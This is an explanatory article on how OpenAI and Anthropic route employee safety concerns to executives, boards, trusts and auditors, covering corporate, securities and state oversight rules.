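A compliance officer can investigate a report about a dangerous model but usually can't stop its release. Executives and the board of directors above them have that power. People outside the company also influence how boards use it. Two state attorneys general set safety conditions for OpenAI, Anthropic has had to follow stock-market rules since November 2026, and several developers are about to hire outside auditors for their safety controls.

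### OpenAI's committees

OpenAI's Compliance team can escalate a safety concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Which one it chooses matters because the advisory group has no power to stop anything.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group from its own staff. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. An employee whose concern reaches the group has at least brought it to people who understand the subject.

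OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member until that September. The committee can demand information from management and hold back a release. However, OpenAI leaves it to Compliance and its experts to refer concerns "as appropriate", so the committee may never hear from an employee who wants it to stop a launch.

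Under OpenAI's policy, serious allegations of misconduct may go to the Audit Committee instead. The policy does not define "serious" or specify whether the committee can order a new investigation if it finds the first one inadequate.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions. These include:

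- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's Attorney General advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

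The rule on directors is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its public purpose on every question, including safety. The rule on the chair provides some independence, though when the conditions took effect, nearly all the Foundation's other directors also sat on the board of the company they were overseeing.

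Advance notice would give Delaware a chance to object if OpenAI tried to weaken the committee. It does not cover dangerous models or staff complaints, and neither attorney general announced a condition about reporting channels. If the committee ignored a warning, the states would probably find out only through an incident report or from an employee. OpenAI's policy tells staff they can report potentially catastrophic safety issues to the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

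### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send each Risk Report they approve to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors. They must include their decision and the internal reviewers' comments.

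A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Otherwise, the directors hear about the decision afterwards. They could still overrule the chief executive, but they would have to reverse a decision that the company might already be carrying out.

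Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Trust elects four directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a single special share. This majority lets the co-founders decide who gets the other three seats. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, chairs the board.

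Anthropic has promised to include a board member among the recipients of any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy does not require that member to be independent of management. Because Anthropic's president is also a director, the company could have kept its December 2025 arrangement, which sent such complaints to the president, and still met the new commitment.

Anthropic's board has more independent candidates. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive. But Anthropic's February policy does not mention this committee, and promises the quarterly updates on staff reports to the whole board.

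Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025, is one of the company's co-founders. His shares were worth about $20 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock-market launch, and he has one of the seven votes that decide how the founders use their special share. An employee who wanted to delay a profitable model might prefer an investigator with less at stake, though these interests don't mean Kaplan would dismiss a fair complaint.

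Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic says they hold no equity in the company and do not share in its profits. Sitting trustees choose new ones.

The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can remove the directors it elects and replace them with others who would. This power is a strong threat over a year but little use for stopping a launch next week. The trustees may also not know when to use it, because Anthropic promises them its Risk Reports but not the updates on staff reports that the board receives.

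After reading Anthropic's share prospectus, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The second criticism matters more for staff reports. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and trustees asked to judge whether a missing test was important might need technical advice from someone other than the executives who approved the launch.

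| Body | Who appoints it | What it receives | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Test results, plans for safeguards and any concerns Compliance escalates | Nothing by itself |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Safety information from management and any concerns Compliance escalates | A model's release |
| OpenAI's Audit Committee | The board | Serious misconduct allegations, if OpenAI chooses to notify it | No stated power over releases |
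| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated in the policy | Risk Reports and, by default, staff reports | A release, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust (four seats) and shareholders (three) | Approved Risk Reports and quarterly updates on staff reports | A release, by overruling the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its sitting trustees | Approved Risk Reports | A release that relies heavily on marginal risk; otherwise only indirectly, by replacing directors |

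### What listed companies must do

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which brought it under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 301 requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them.

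Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) have been subject to these rules for years. xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, so it came under the rules in June, when SpaceX sold shares to the public. OpenAI doesn't seem to have listed its shares yet, so its Audit Committee probably has no such duty.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which must still have independent members and set up the complaint procedures. A newly listed company has up to a year to finish appointing those members.

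Most safety concerns are not about accounting, so section 301 doesn't require the audit committee to provide a channel for them. For example, it doesn't cover an engineer's concern that a filter is too weak to stop a model from helping someone make a nerve agent. It would cover a concern that the company had paid compensation to a victim and left the cost out of its accounts. It might not cover a concern that the company told investors the filter was strong when its own tests showed otherwise, because that is more about statements to investors than accounting, though a sensible audit committee would want to know.

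Such overlaps become more common when a company lists its shares. The risks in Anthropic's prospectus include uncertainty over how the company will prevent its models from causing harm, so false assurances about its safeguards could mislead shareholders as well as users. Section 806 of the same act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. They can report it to a supervisor without contacting the SEC first.

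When a company uses one hotline for every kind of complaint, as many do, a safety report benefits from a system that the law requires for accounting complaints. But the audit committee's legal duty covers only complaints about accounting and auditing, so a company could send all others to its lawyers and still comply with section 301.

Delaware law may fill part of this gap, because it requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most important risks. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. A shareholder of Anthropic or OpenAI, both Delaware companies, might make a similar argument if a model caused a disaster and staff warnings had never reached the board.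 Such lawsuits rarely succeed, and they are brought after the harm has occurred.

### Whether auditors will test the channels

None of the outside checks now planned clearly requires anyone to test a reporting channel for safety concerns. An auditor could do this without much difficulty by submitting a made-up report, recording how long the company took to reply, and then reading a sample of closed cases to see who had investigated them.

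Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An early draft of California's SB 53 contained a similar requirement, but legislators removed it. The Illinois act does not seem to tell auditors specifically to examine how staff report concerns, though they may do so if a developer describes its channels in the safety framework it must publish. Auditors would have something definite to check if the developer promised quarterly reports to the board, but not if it merely mentioned a hotline.

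The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies and starts sooner, but it is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
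2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This arrangement gives no role to staff who report concerns. The board committee hears from the people who run the controls and the people who check them, so the Accord provides no route to the committee for an employee who thinks both groups have missed something. The Accord does not require a company to count its hotline among its internal controls, but if the company did, the auditor would have to assess it.

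The Accord also has no means of enforcement. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says the Accord sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and leaves open what the auditors must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not establish a common auditor. The companies plan to develop the standards themselves at regular meetings. Trump has also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says its job is to coordinate policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

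The Accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. A company that hires its auditor in the last week of December will meet the target, but the auditor will have little time to examine anything before the committee meets.

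About once a year, Anthropic already commissions an outside review of whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could reasonably check the reporting channels by asking whether the board received every quarterly update and whether staff could choose whom to report to. But the review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could find that Anthropic had investigated every report promptly without asking whether the investigators had reached the right conclusions.

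Under section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, large listed companies must have an outside auditor assess their controls over financial reporting, which can include procedures for accounting complaints, such as a hotline. Newly listed companies are exempt until their second annual report, so the requirement should first apply to Anthropic's report for 2027. An auditor could then test whether employees can safely report accounting errors without anyone having tested whether they can safely report a dangerous model.

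### Executives' control over safety decisions

Critics of these arrangements object that the executives who want to launch a model also have too much control over complaints about it. A board can overrule those executives, but it gets most of its information from them.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both accounts could be true, since directors can lose confidence in what an executive tells them without objecting to any particular product.

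The episode suggests that even a board with full legal power may be unable to use it against a popular chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see something similar happening there. The episode also shows why a reporting channel should reach directors without passing through management. If an executive has told the board that a test took place, an employee who knows that it didn't may be the only person who can correct the claim.

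OpenAI replies that judging a safety concern can be a "high context endeavor", best done by the people who work on the model. Anthropic gives its officer wide discretion, partly because tests for dangerous capabilities change too quickly for the board to approve each one in advance. This is a good argument for involving experts, because a lawyer or a retired executive probably couldn't tell whether a model scored poorly on a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because the test was badly designed.

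The need for expertise is a weaker argument for letting the person who approved a launch investigate a complaint about it, as Anthropic does by default. Both companies employ many researchers who had no part in any given launch and could advise an independent director. Some complaints also take little expertise to investigate, such as a complaint that a required test has no result.

Anthropic applies a stricter standard to the outsiders who review its Risk Reports, requiring technical experience and excluding anyone with a financial interest in the company. Few of its staff could meet the financial condition because many own shares, but an outside expert could meet both conditions. The board could hire one whenever someone reported a concern about the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.
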